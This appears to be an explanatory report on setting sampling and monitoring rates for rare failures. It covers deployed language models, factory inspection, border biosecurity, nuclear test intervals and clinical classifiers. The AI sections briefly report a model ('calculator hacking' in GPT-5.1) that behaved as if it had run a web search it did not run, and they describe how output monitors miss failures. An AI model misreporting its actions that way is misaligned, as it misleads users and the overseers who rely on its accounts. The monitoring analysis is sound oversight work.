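# Using simulators to set sampling and monitoring rates for rare failures in AI systems

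## How sampling finds rare failures and what a simulator adds

In quality control and software monitoring, sampling means checking part of what a process produces to infer the quality of the rest. Factories measure some of the parts they make. Hospitals ask a second radiologist to reread some scans. Companies that run AI systems read a fraction of the systems' answers, or have another program do so. The fraction checked is the sampling rate. Operators want it high enough to find the failures that matter but low enough to afford, which is hard when failures are rare.

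An operator can choose the rate by building a simulator, a stand-in for the deployed system where they can count failures before customers encounter any. This works only as well as the simulator's behaviour matches that of the real system, a property called fidelity. The statistics of sampling come first here because they determine what the operator needs to know.

If a language model writes 10 million replies a day for a service and falsely claims to have searched the web in 1 of every 100,000, the failure rate is 0.001%, or 100 bad replies a day. The example is invented, but the rate is ordinary. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports measured rates from about 0.1 to 110 per 100,000 replies in real ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI, across nine categories of disallowed content such as harassment and hate.

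### The chance of catching a failure

Suppose the operator picks replies at random and passes each one to a monitor, which may be a person, a test or another model. Write p for the failure rate and s for the monitor's sensitivity, the probability that it flags a failure it is shown. A checked reply leads to a catch only if the reply is bad and the monitor flags it, and the probability of both is s times p. The probability of no catch from one reply is therefore 1 − sp, and the probability of no catch from n replies is that number multiplied by itself n times. Subtract from one:

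chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − sp)ⁿ

The number of checks, n, that gives a 95% chance of catching at least one failure satisfies (1 − sp)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≈ 3/(sp), because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and ln(1 − sp) is very close to −sp when sp is small. With p at 1 in 100,000 and s at 0.8, n is about 374,000 checks a day, or 3.7% of traffic.

With 374,000 checks, the operator can expect to catch three of 100 failures a day. The other 97 reach customers, so sampling at this rate shows that the failure mode exists but does very little to stop it.

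It also doesn't measure the rate well. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Pinterest uses to estimate how often its users see forbidden material. For rare events, the paper approximates the 95% margin of error as 1.96 × √(rate / sample size). Measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within plus or minus 20% of that rate therefore takes 9.6 million replies, nearly a full day's traffic, even with a perfect monitor. Detecting that the failure happens at all takes about one twenty-fifth as many.

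### What a clean sample rules out

The same formula also limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be when an operator has checked n replies and found no failures. If the true failure rate were p and the monitor perfect, the probability of finding no failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that keeps this probability at 5% or more is about 3/n, which gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate. This result is called the rule of three.

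In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or complications in their series of endoscopic operations. They credit the rule to the statistician Hanley and give it for samples of more than 30. A surgeon with 100 operations and no disaster can rule out, at 95% confidence, a disaster rate above 3%. In the running example, 300,000 clean replies rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000, which still allows up to 100 failures a day.

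Even that limit rests on assumptions that deployed AI systems often break, including that the draws are independent. Suppose the operator samples whole conversations of ten replies each, and when a conversation fails, every reply in it fails. Then 300,000 replies amount to only 30,000 independent draws, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

The process must also stay the same between the sample and the period the operator cares about. Williams and colleagues tracked failure rates week by week and found that the rate in the typical category varied more within the life of one model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to a model during its life, for instance to its standing instructions. Whatever the cause, a March sample with no failures is weak evidence about the failure rate in April.

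If the monitor flags only a share s of the failures it sees, the limit becomes 3/(sn), and if s is unknown, the sample sets no limit. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) give an example in *Catching One in Five*. Their company, Lumivate, runs a conversational agent that takes food and drink orders, and an automated gate decides whether each test conversation passes. The gate flagged none of the 100 conversations in one batch, so the rule of three would put the share of faulty conversations at no more than about 3%. Human review of the same batch confirmed 23 distinct defects.

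The gate missed the defects because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded assertion. A language model in the same pipeline graded the quality of the replies and noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but the gate did not use those notes. The test conversations came from a script that favoured difficult orders, and a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects, so the figures may not carry over to other systems. In any system, though, a count of zero from a monitor can mean either that there were no failures to find or that the monitor could not detect them.

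Williams and colleagues used a careful version of the rule of three in the plan they registered before looking at real traffic from GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's models. They wanted to rule out any new kind of misbehaviour above a certain rate. One occurrence seemed too little to rely on, so they assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once and kept the total chance of missing any of them to 5%. With about 700,000 sampled replies, the lowest rate they could rule out was 0.00286%, or about 3 in 100,000. The plain rule of three would have given 0.4 in 100,000 for the same sample, so requiring ten occurrences and allowing for ten new kinds made the limit nearly seven times higher. Even this limit holds only if the draws are independent and the audit catches every new kind that appears at least ten times.

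### False alarms and the corrected failure rate

So far, the monitor's only errors have been missed failures. Real monitors also flag replies that are fine, and when failures are rare, these false alarms soon outnumber the real failures caught.

Suppose a monitor checks a million replies, 10 of which are failures. It has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, both good figures. It catches 9 of the 10 failures, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 good replies, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are real failures.

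The proportion of flags that are false depends on how the failure rate compares with the false-positive rate. Dobi and colleagues give a milder example where 0.1% of the material breaks the rules and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, so about half the flags are false. Missed failures can lower the measured rate by at most the share the monitor misses, but false alarms can inflate it by a factor that grows without limit as the true rate falls. Pinterest therefore tunes its grader mainly to avoid false positives, while keeping its sensitivity above a minimum.

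If the operator knows how often the monitor errs, there is a way to work back from flags to failures. Write f for the false-positive rate and q for the share of checked replies that the monitor flags. Flags come from failures it catches and good replies it wrongly flags:

q = sp + f(1 − p)

Solving for the failure rate gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives it again for language models that grade the output of other models.

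In the example, the monitor flags 1,009 replies in a million, so q is 0.1009%. With s at 90% and f at exactly 0.1%, the formula gives the correct failure rate, 1 in 100,000. If the operator tested the monitor on a batch of good replies and estimated the false-positive rate f at 0.09%, the formula would give 12 in 100,000. An estimate of 0.11% would give minus 10 in 100,000, which is impossible.

The subtraction is least reliable when the failure rate is far below the false-positive rate, which is also when an operator most needs the correction. In that case q and f are nearly equal, and a tiny error in either one swamps the difference between them. Chance alone can produce such an error. The number of false alarms in a million replies has a standard deviation of about 32, while there are only 9 catches. To know f well enough to estimate the failure rate to within half its value, at 95% confidence,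 the operator would need about 190 million good replies with labels that are certainly correct. In Dobi and colleagues' formula for the variance, uncertainty about false positives likewise dominates when violations are rare. They usually publish the uncorrected figure and apply the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example it is 99% of the measured rate.

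A poor monitor also causes problems. If it flags bad replies only slightly more often than good ones, s − f is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the margin of error can then widen sharply, however common the failure is. If the monitor flags nothing, as in the food-ordering case, the formula returns zero or less whatever the true failure rate is, as Zhang and colleagues themselves point out.

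The practical solution is usually to have people read every flagged reply and discard the false alarms. Dividing the 9 confirmed failures by the million checks and by the 90% sensitivity again gives a rate of 1 in 100,000, with no subtraction needed. People have to read about 1,009 flagged replies to find those 9 failures. Measuring the sensitivity still requires a collection of known failures, and gathering 100 of them from live traffic at a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean reading 10 million replies without missing a failure.

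### Sporadic and persistent failures

The analysis above treats failures as sporadic, meaning that each reply fails or not by chance and an unchecked failure ends with that reply. For sporadic failures, the fraction of replies checked is what matters. An operator who checks 3.7% of replies with 80% sensitivity catches about 3% of the failures, and it makes little difference whether the checks run all day or in one batch at midnight.

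A persistent failure continues until someone repairs it. For example, an update might break the connection to the search tool, making one reply in ten wrong from then on. Few checks are needed to find this fault. With the same 80% sensitivity, checking 36 replies gives a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong reply. The main concern is the interval between checks, because the damage grows until someone notices the fault.

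If the fault starts at a random moment, the operator looks at regular intervals of length T, and each look finds the fault with probability c, then the average detection delay is

T × (1/c − 1/2)

If a look always catches the fault, c is 1 and the average delay is half the interval. When each look covers 36 replies, c is 0.95, and an operator who looks once a day finds the fault after 13 hours on average, by which time about 550,000 customers have had a bad reply. Looking every hour cuts the average delay to 33 minutes and the number of bad replies to about 23,000. This requires checking only 864 replies a day, less than 0.01% of traffic. But the formula applies only if each look has an independent chance of catching the fault. A monitor that cannot detect this particular fault will miss it at every look, so shortening the interval does not help.

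Malek (2019), in *Monitorology*, surveys ways to schedule checks on computer systems in general. An operator can check at set times, when some event occurs, or both, and can check more often once the system seems to be in danger. He reports trying intervals from 2 to 16 seconds in malware-detection software and finding that detection got only slightly worse as the interval grew, provided he adjusted the alarm threshold. This is roughly what one would expect of a persistent failure that leaves plenty of evidence, since malware tends to keep running. The best interval depends on the resources each check uses and the harm each hour of delay does, a calculation that factories and nuclear plants have made for decades.

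Language model failures are often both persistent and sporadic. A new model brings a habit that persists but appears in only a small share of replies. Williams and colleagues describe one such habit, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For such failures, both the fraction of replies checked and the timing of the checks matter. Suppose the failure rate in the running example rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 after an update. An operator who spreads 374,000 checks evenly over the day makes 260 a minute and can expect the first catch within about five minutes. If the operator instead runs all the checks at midnight, the increase may go unnoticed for most of a day.

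### The sampling rate depends on the failure rate

The number of checks needed is about 3/(sp), so the operator needs the failure rate p to choose it, but p is what the operator was hoping to learn by sampling. The table shows how much the number of checks depends on p for a monitor with 80% sensitivity and a 95% chance of catching at least one failure.

| True failure rate | Checks needed | Share of one day's 10 million replies |
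|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,700 | 0.04% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 374,000 | 3.7% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.7 million | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 37 million | nearly four days of traffic |

An operator who has no idea which row applies cannot say whether 0.04% of traffic is plenty or whether checking everything is too little.

The usual first step is a pilot. When Pinterest starts measuring a new kind of violation, Dobi and colleagues take a starting rate from a small pilot study or a similar policy and use it to work out the daily sample. This is reasonable for violations common enough to turn up in a pilot, but if failures occur in 1 in 100,000 replies, a pilot of 10,000 replies will most likely find none. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 for the failure rate. An operator who took that limit as the actual rate would settle on about 12,500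 checks a day and have less than a 10% chance of catching even one failure on a given day.

The operator could instead start with a very high sampling rate and lower it as evidence comes in. This works eventually, but the evidence consists of failures that have already reached customers, and the operator has to start over after introducing a new model or feature.

### What a simulator supplies

A simulator can provide some of these numbers before deployment. It can be used to estimate the failure rate and the monitor's sensitivity, test competing sampling plans, and indicate where failures cluster.

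The most obvious use of a simulator is to estimate the failure rate. In deployment simulation, a method from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, the unreleased model writes the next reply in conversations that real users had with an earlier model, and graders count the failures. The share of replies that fail is a forecast of the failure rate after release, and so provides the p in the formula. But seeing a rare failure once takes as many simulated replies as real ones. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, and the OpenAI team lists such rare catastrophes among the method's limits. Estimates based on only a few failures are also imprecise. A single failure in 100,000 simulated conversations is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 100,000.

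Unlike live traffic, a simulator lets the operator test the model without involving customers and send it the same conversation a thousand times. The simulated traffic can also contain far more risky cases than real traffic does, as long as the operator reweights the results afterwards (importance sampling). If the forecast is still too low, the sampling rate based on it will also be too low.

Sensitivity is easier to measure in a simulator than in real traffic, because the operator can plant failures and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 80 out of 100 planted failures, the 95% range for its sensitivity runs from about 71% to 87%. In the running example, that puts the number of checks needed between 345,000 and 421,000, a small range compared with the tenfold steps in the table above. A hundred examples are therefore enough for planning, provided they are as hard to spot as natural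 failures. More blatant ones make the monitor look better than it is. In the food-ordering system of Zhang and colleagues, a wrong-language reply was visible in a single message, whereas a phantom item in the customer's basket showed up only when someone compared several messages. A test made up of wrong-language replies would have revealed little about how well a monitor catches phantom items.

To test sampling plans before using them on a live system, an operator needs a simulation in which the true failure rate is known, so that each plan's estimate can be compared with it. Dobi and colleagues generated 300,000 artificial items, 0.5% of them violations, and repeatedly drew samples of 10,000. Favouring items that a classifier had scored as risky made the margin of error about 46% narrower than sampling by number of views alone. Favouring them much more strongly made it 2.9 times wider than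 the moderate version, because a few items with very large weights then dominated each estimate.

In *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, a master's thesis at Vilnius University, Leipus (2026) simulated an online marketplace with counterfeit listings, an imperfect classifier and imperfect human moderators. Most of the uncertainty in his estimates came from reweighting the sample and correcting for the moderators' mistakes, and little came from the classifier. An operator in that position should spend money on better moderators before a better classifier. His evidence for targeted sampling is weaker than he suggests. The plan he singles out gave a smaller error than plain random sampling, but it included at least 20% of all listings, against 5% or 10% for the random samples, so some of the gain may come from checking more listings. Leipus also points out that he knows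 the true rate in his study only because he set it, and that real platforms don't know theirs.

The fourth use of a simulator is to find where failures occur. Suppose simulated runs of the 10-million-reply service show that 80 of the 100 daily failures fall in the 5% of replies that involve a web search. The failure rate within that 5% is 16 in 100,000, so 23,000 checks there give a 95% chance of catching a failure, about a sixteenth of the 374,000 needed across all replies. But those checks can never find the 20 failures that happen elsewhere, or any failure mode that the simulator did not produce, so dropping random checks on the remaining traffic altogether would be rash.

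All four uses depend on fidelity, which is easier to discuss if we divide a simulator into the system, its inputs and its environment. The system is what is being tested, such as a language model, or a simplified copy of it. The inputs are what people or other machines send to the system. The environment is everything else the system acts on or depends on, such as the tools it can call, the files it can change, and the software that connects it to users. In a driving simulator, the system is the car's software, the inputs are the sensor readings, and the environment is the road and everyone else on it.

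A simulation can get the model, the inputs or the environment wrong, and an operator can sometimes tell which. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own past conversations with users. Because the model and the inputs were both real, a difference between the simulated and real failure rates pointed to the environment. They then gave GPT-5.4 conversations from its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and the change in the simulated rate showed the effect of out-of-date inputs. A developer can run the actual model and usually has recent conversations to use as inputs. The environment is harder to reproduce when a model can edit files or send requests over a network, because connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast.

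## Inspection intervals in factories, at borders and in nuclear plants

Machines are easier to simulate than language models. Engineers usually know how a pump or a press can fail, and they have records of how often it has failed. Models of factories, border checks and nuclear plants were therefore among the first used to decide how often to check. Most of the faults persist once they occur, so the main choice is the interval between checks.

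### The cheapest interval

Suppose a check costs c, faults start at a rate of λ per day, and an undetected fault does h worth of harm per day. An operator who checks every T days spends c/T a day on checks. If every check finds any fault that is present, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average, so undetected faults cost λhT/2 a day. Together:

cost per day = c/T + λhT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to T is zero, which means −c/T² + λh/2 = 0, or

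T = √(2c / (λh))

If a check costs $200, faults occur at a rate of 0.01 a day and a fault does $1,000 of harm a day, T is √40, or about 6.3 days. The table shows what other intervals would cost, rounded to the dollar.

| Interval | Checks, per day | Undetected faults, per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $200 | $5 | $205 |
| 3 days | $67 | $15 | $82 |
| 6.3 days | $32 | $32 | $63 |
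| 13 days | $15 | $65 | $80 |
| 20 days | $10 | $100 | $110 |

The total cost changes slowly near its minimum, so doubling or halving the best interval raises it by only 25%. The best interval depends on the square root of the fault rate. If an operator's simulator gets that rate wrong by a factor of four, the chosen interval is therefore wrong by a factor of two, and the total cost is again 25% higher. A hundredfold error in the rate makes the total cost about five times the minimum.

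The formula assumes that faults start at a constant rate and persist until a check finds them, that harm grows in proportion to time, and that repair is immediate. It also assumes that checks cause no faults themselves and that the interval is short compared with the average time between faults, here 100 days. The assumption most likely to fail is that every check finds the fault. If a check finds it only with probability d, the average delay is T × (1/d − 1/2), as in the previous section, and the best interval becomes

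T = √(c / (λh(1/d − 1/2)))

With d at one half, the operator in the example should check every 3.7 days instead of every 6.3.

More elaborate models give similar results. *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012) analyses a process that can go wrong in two ways, each with its own rate and cost. In its numerical example, the best fixed interval lengthens as checks become more expensive, and when checks are free it is as short as possible. If checks are too far apart, the losses from undetected faults are so large that it is better not to start the process.

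### A simulated production line

The formula treats a process as one machine with one inspector. On a real production line, items take different routes through many machines, and an inspector who samples finished items is indirectly sampling the machines that made them. Rotondo (2010), in *Analysis of Inspection Policy and Risk in High Product Mix Multi-Stage Flexible Manufacturing Systems*, built a simulator to find out how well this sampling monitors each machine.

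She modelled part of a real factory, with five stations of three to five parallel machines each, followed by an inspection station. Her simulator is a discrete-event model, which jumps from one event to the next, such as an item arriving or a machine breaking down. She used the company's records to estimate processing times, waiting times, which machines items went to, and how often machines failed. Two products passed through all five stations. The sampling plan ignored the others, which each visited only one station.

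On each machine at the fifth station, the plan sent every nth item of each monitored product to inspection. In one of Rotondo's scenarios, it took every third item of one product and every fifth of the other. The two products made up only 12% and 2% of the items at that station, so the plan inspected about one item in 23. Further up the line, items overtook one another and spread across different machines, so the number of uninspected items between two inspected ones varied almost at random.

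Rotondo compared two sampling intervals, one almost half the other. She does not give the company's actual intervals in this comparison, for confidentiality. On every machine she examined, the number of uninspected items between samples and the time between samples both fell roughly in proportion to the interval.

In the simulation, cutting the time items took to cross the factory's line by about 35% left the number of uninspected items between samples unchanged, because samples were scheduled by item count and the proportions of the products stayed the same. The time between samples stayed the same or grew. It grew when items crossed faster because the line held fewer of them, so fewer arrived at each machine per hour. Many of the staff had expected faster crossing to be a cheaper way to get information about quality sooner.

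In a second set of runs, Rotondo kept the sampling interval fixed and made machines produce defective items. The factory's rule was to stop a machine when four of its last five inspected items were defective. Stopping it at two of the last three instead cut both the number of defective items made before discovery and the time to discovery by almost 75%. She reports the counts only on a relative scale, but they can be roughly estimated for the scenario with one item in 23 inspected. A machine whose output is nearly all defective would make about 80 defective items before the fourth is inspected, and about 34 before the second.

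By that calculation, the stricter rule should save 57%, less than Rotondo's figure. One possible reason is that she started the fault on all of a station's machines at once and ended each run when the rule was triggered. Her runs may therefore record the first machine caught, which would favour a rule that needs fewer samples. Either way, the gain came from changing what counts as an alarm, without extra inspections.

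A stricter rule also stops machines in good order more often. Rotondo simulated such a machine, which still made 5% of its items defective by chance. The two-out-of-three rule would have stopped it after 15 of 2,135 samples, or 0.7%, while the four-out-of-five rule never did. A formula can check the simulator here, because the probability of at least two defective items in three is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725%.

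The most defective items got through when routine maintenance only partly repaired a machine. The machine then worked properly for a while, so the next few inspected items were good, which reset the evidence of a fault. An operator who simulated only faults that stay constant until repair would expect the factory to discover faults sooner than it actually would.

Rotondo had limited access to the company's records, so she validated the model mainly by asking production staff whether its behaviour looked right. The thresholds at which the factory required an extra inspection also matched the extremes in her simulation. This is reasonable evidence, though weaker than a comparison with recorded faults. The model's result on line speed adds some support, because it differed from the staff's view for an easily understood reason.

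Koskiahde (2026), in *Investigating inspection strategies and inspection room capacity with a discrete-event simulation model*, made a more direct comparison. He simulated a company's inspection of incoming materials, where inspectors may skip some deliveries. In one standard plan, they check every delivery until a certain number in a row have passed, then check only a fraction, and return to checking everything after a failure. His model skipped 11% more deliveries than the company actually skipped, and some of the real figures fell outside the range of the simulated ones. Koskiahde still considers the model good enough to compare inspection strategies, which is fair if the error affects them about equally. A manager using the model to decide how many inspectors to hire would first have to correct for the 11% difference.

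### Six hundred items at the border

Customs and biosecurity officers look for seeds, insects and diseases in imported goods, most of which are clean. Australian plant inspectors may check 600 units from a consignment, a number that comes from the same formula as the rule of three. If 0.5% of units are contaminated, the probability that 600 random units are all clean is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the inspectors have a 95.1% chance of finding at least one that is contaminated. The smallest sample that gives at least a 95% chance is 598 units.

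The number assumes perfect inspection. Inspectors who notice contamination 80% of the time need about 750 checks for the same 95%.

The fixed number also doesn't reflect anything officers learned from earlier inspections. Le, Waring and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive sampling method to monitor low-risk pathways with limited surveillance resources*, propose adjusting the number based on the inspection record. Their method is meant for large streams of imports that officers already consider low-risk and have little time to inspect. It is designed to confirm that contamination is still below a limit, not to measure it precisely.

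The method starts from past inspections. If officers have checked N items and found y contaminated, a beta distribution with parameters y + 0.5 and N − y + 0.5 describes what they should believe about the true contamination rate. In the main example, N is 10,000 and y is 6. The rate has a 95% probability of being below about 0.11%, and this becomes the threshold for detecting a change. The regulator sets a second, higher threshold, here 0.5%, at which the stream no longer counts as low-risk.

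After each quarter's inspections, officers add the new results to the record and recalculate the distribution. The stream is green if they can be 95% sure that its rate is below the change threshold, orange if they can be 95% sure only that it is below 0.5%, and red otherwise. The number of inspections for the next quarter is the smallest that would turn the stream orange or red with 95% probability if its rate had risen above 0.5%. That probability is an average over the possible rates above 0.5%, weighted by how likely they are given the past record. In the example, the next quarter requires 756 inspections.

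Because the record is so clean, one contaminated item among the 756 turns the stream orange. If the true rate has risen to exactly 0.5%, there is a 2.3% chance that none of the 756 items is contaminated and the rise is missed. With 600 inspections, that chance would be 4.9%.

Le and colleagues simulated three situations and compared their method with the fixed sample of 600 and with an older method by Robinson and colleagues. The older method sets the sample large enough to reject the assumption that the rate is above the limit, so the number of inspections rises steeply as the rate approaches the limit.

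In the routine situation, 0.12% of items were contaminated throughout. The fixed rule used the fewest inspections, the adaptive method more, and the older method the most. The number of inspections under the adaptive method also varied widely from quarter to quarter, because a few chance finds turned the stream orange and increased the next sample. The method was also partly responding to a real difference, since the record supplied at the start had a contamination rate of 0.06%, half the simulated rate.

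The extra inspections reduce confusion. At a rate of 0.12%, a sample of 600 contains no contaminated items about half the time, but about one sample in 27 contains three or more. An officer looking only at a sample with three or more would estimate the rate at 0.5% or higher, at least four times the true rate.

In the risky situation, the contamination rate jumped from 0.12% to 2% in the fifth quarter, and all three methods found sharply more contaminated items. This was an easy test, because at 2% a sample of 600 contains 12 contaminated items on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 180,000. In the very-low-risk situation, with a rate of 0.01%, the adaptive method settled close to 600 inspections, while the older method used almost twice as many. The adaptive method therefore saves work compared with the older one, but not compared with the fixed rule.

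A long clean record can also delay the strongest warning. Suppose the rate jumps to 2% in the quarter after those 10,000 inspections. Officers would find about 15 contaminated items among the 756, bringing the full record to 21 in 10,756, or 0.2%. The stream would turn orange rather than red, even though its rate was four times the limit. When Le and colleagues repeated this first quarter 100 times at each of several rates, red became frequent only above 3%. Dropping old results sooner would speed up the red warning, but a shorter record usually requires more inspections each quarter. Officers should therefore treat orange as a reason to investigate.

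All of these simulations drew contaminated items independently from a very large stream and assumed perfect inspection. They show that the method works when its assumptions hold. In practice, many pests may arrive in the same shipment, and then the draws are not independent.

### Test intervals in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant has pumps, valves and generators that sit idle until an emergency. A fault in one of them can stay hidden until someone tests the equipment, so the important quantity is its unavailability, the probability that it would fail if needed at a random moment.

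If faults occur at a rate of λ per day, the probability that a fault is present t days after a successful test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This probability grows from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. Its average is

unavailability ≈ λT/2

A hypothetical emergency generator that develops a hidden fault once every 1,000 days on average would be unavailable 1.5% of the time if tested every 30 days, and 4.5% of the time if tested every 90 days.

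Testing more often helps only up to a point, because a test may take the equipment out of service. If each one does so for τ days, the unavailability becomes λT/2 + τ/T. This has the same form as the cost formula and is lowest when T = √(2τ/λ). For a generator that each test takes out of service for four hours, the best interval is about 18 days, and more frequent testing would make it less likely to be ready.

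Whether 4.5% is acceptable depends on what else would have to go wrong, which a plant works out with a probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list events that could start an accident, such as losing the outside power supply, and the combinations of further failures that would then lead to reactor core damage. They multiply the probabilities along each combination and add up the results. The assessment gives two main figures, core damage frequency and large early release frequency, which is the rate of accidents that release a lot of radioactive material early on. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses both figures in its guides on plant changes.

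Suppose the plant has two of these generators and needs only one, and staff test both on the same day. After t days, the probability that both have failed independently is about (λt)², which averages λ²T²/3 over the interval. This average is 0.03% with tests every 30 days and 0.27% with tests every 90 days, so tripling the interval multiplies the pair's unavailability by nine, compared with three for a single generator. Testing the generators alternately, half an interval apart, cuts the pair's average by more than a third, to 5λ²T²/24, without adding tests.

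Suppose the plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and staff fail to restore it in time after 1 in 100 of these losses. If both generators are tested on the same day every 30 days, the core damage frequency from this combination is 0.05 × 0.0003 × 0.01, or 0.15 in a million per year. Testing every 60 days raises it to 0.6 in a million, and every 90 days to 1.35 in a million. A real assessment adds up many such combinations, but the effect of changing the test interval is calculated in the same way.

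Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's general guide to such decisions, treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per reactor per year as very small. For large early releases, the threshold is one in 10 million. An increase in core damage frequency of up to 10 in a million can still be acceptable if the plant's total is low enough. In the example, lengthening the interval from 30 to 60 days adds 0.45 in a million, which is below the core damage threshold, while lengthening it to 90 days adds 1.2 in a million and would need a stronger justification.

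Test intervals are a legal matter in the United States because the NRC requires plants to include surveillance requirements in their technical specifications, the operating limits attached to a licence. The NRC's companion guide 1.177, *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021), covers using risk information to change these intervals. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a trade association, published the industry's own procedure, NEI 04-10, as *Risk-Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 5b* (2007), and the NRC reviewed and approved it. A plant that adopts the procedure can move its test intervals into a programme it controls, except those for tests that depend on an event or on the condition of the equipment, or that another programme already governs.

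A plant that lengthens an interval must keep monitoring the equipment, and shorten the interval again if the equipment does worse than the risk assessment assumed. There has been disagreement over how closely the regulator should watch. In *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks*, NEI reports that the NRC reversed an earlier violation and agreed that plants may decide, without its oversight, how often to do their own maintenance checks. NEI says the opposite decision would have sent 270 changes for further review with little benefit to safety. NEI represents the plants, which save money when they test less. However, the NRC advises its inspectors to consider reviewing tests whose intervals have changed.

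### Where the numbers come from

Nobody could measure a core damage frequency of one in 100,000 years by waiting for accidents, so the risk assessment calculates it from the rates of more common events that people can count. If 200 similar generators each run for ten years and develop a fault once in 1,000 days on average, their owners will see about 730 faults, enough to know the rate to within about 7%. The same approach would help with any rare failure that happens only when several more common problems occur together, provided someone can measure each problem and knows how they depend on one another.

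Staff can then keep checking the model against the results of ordinary tests. Over three years, the two generators in the example should develop about two faults in total. If staff find six, the assumed rate is probably too low, because a correct rate would produce six or more only about once in 40 times. The plant can correct the rate and shorten the interval well before the error contributes to an accident.

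A simulator is much less useful without measured detection rates. Siebers, Sherman and Aickelin (2010), in *Development of a Cargo Screening Process Simulator*, modelled the search for stowaways at the port of Calais. More than 900,000 lorries passed through in a year, and officers found people in about 0.3% of them, but nobody knew how many they had missed. The true share would be 0.33% if officers caught nine in ten of the lorries carrying people, and 0.9% if they caught one in three. Sensor manufacturers promised detection rates close to 100%, but independent tests did not confirm this, and the real rates also varied with how busy and tired the staff were. Siebers and colleagues had to guess many of their inputs, and presented the model as a way to find out which data to collect.

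Measured rates are still not enough if the list of faults is incomplete, because an unlisted failure mode adds nothing to the calculated risk. Faults that disable several machines at once are especially important to list. Suppose one in 20 of each generator's faults has a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, and disables both generators. With tests every 30 days, both would be unavailable at the same time about 0.1% of the time, more than three times the 0.03% calculated for independent faults. Engineers who left shared fuel off the list would have the right fault rate for each generator but would still test too rarely.

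## Sampling plans for deployed classifiers in mammography and content moderation

When a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, classifies a mammogram as clear, nobody knows whether it was right until a radiologist, a biopsy or a later scan provides the correct answer. These answers, called labels, cost money and can take months to arrive, so an operator has to decide how many cases to label, which ones, and when.

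Hospitals have had little guidance on how to monitor clinical AI. A 2021 review by Wu and colleagues, cited in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), found that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came with a plan for monitoring after release. For *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (2024), Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2023 and found 39 sources that described a specific monitoring method. A third were simulation studies, and only nine reported a method that had been tested or used in a clinic.

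### Adding up small declines

A model's measured accuracy varies from day to day by chance, so one bad day is weak evidence of a fault. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which Page devised for factories in 1954, combines the evidence from many days. To look for a decline, the operator calculates each day

S = max(0, previous S + μ − x − K)

Here x is the day's measured performance and μ is its normal average. K is the reference value, an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up in the sum, S. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long period of good performance doesn't hide a later decline. The operator investigates when S exceeds a threshold, H. A second sum with μ and x swapped detects rises in performance.

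Suppose a model normally scores 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the operator sets K to 0.025 and H to 0.20. A score of 0.80 one day brings the sum to 0.035. A score of 0.84 the next day lowers it to 0.030, and a score of 0.78 the day after raises it to 0.085. Operators usually set K to half the change they want to detect and H to about four standard deviations.

The average run length is the average number of days until an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed, since any alarm is then false, and short after a real change, when it measures the detection delay. Raising H lengthens both the time to a false alarm and the detection delay. To compare two charts fairly, researchers first set them to the same interval between false alarms and then compare their delays. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025)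 rarely found this step in work on AI-based charts.

At the same false-alarm rate, CUSUM detects small declines much faster than a rule that looks at each day separately. A rule that triggers on any day more than three standard deviations below normal gives a false alarm every 741 days on average, and takes an average of 122 days to detect a drop of 0.6 standard deviations. A CUSUM chart with the same false-alarm rate detects that drop in about 22 days.

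### The mammography simulations

In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (2024), Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, tested CUSUM on simulated declines in diagnostic models. They first drew daily scores from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a mean that fell suddenly from 0.86 to 0.83, running 1,000 simulations for each setting. The table gives thresholds and reference values in standard deviations.

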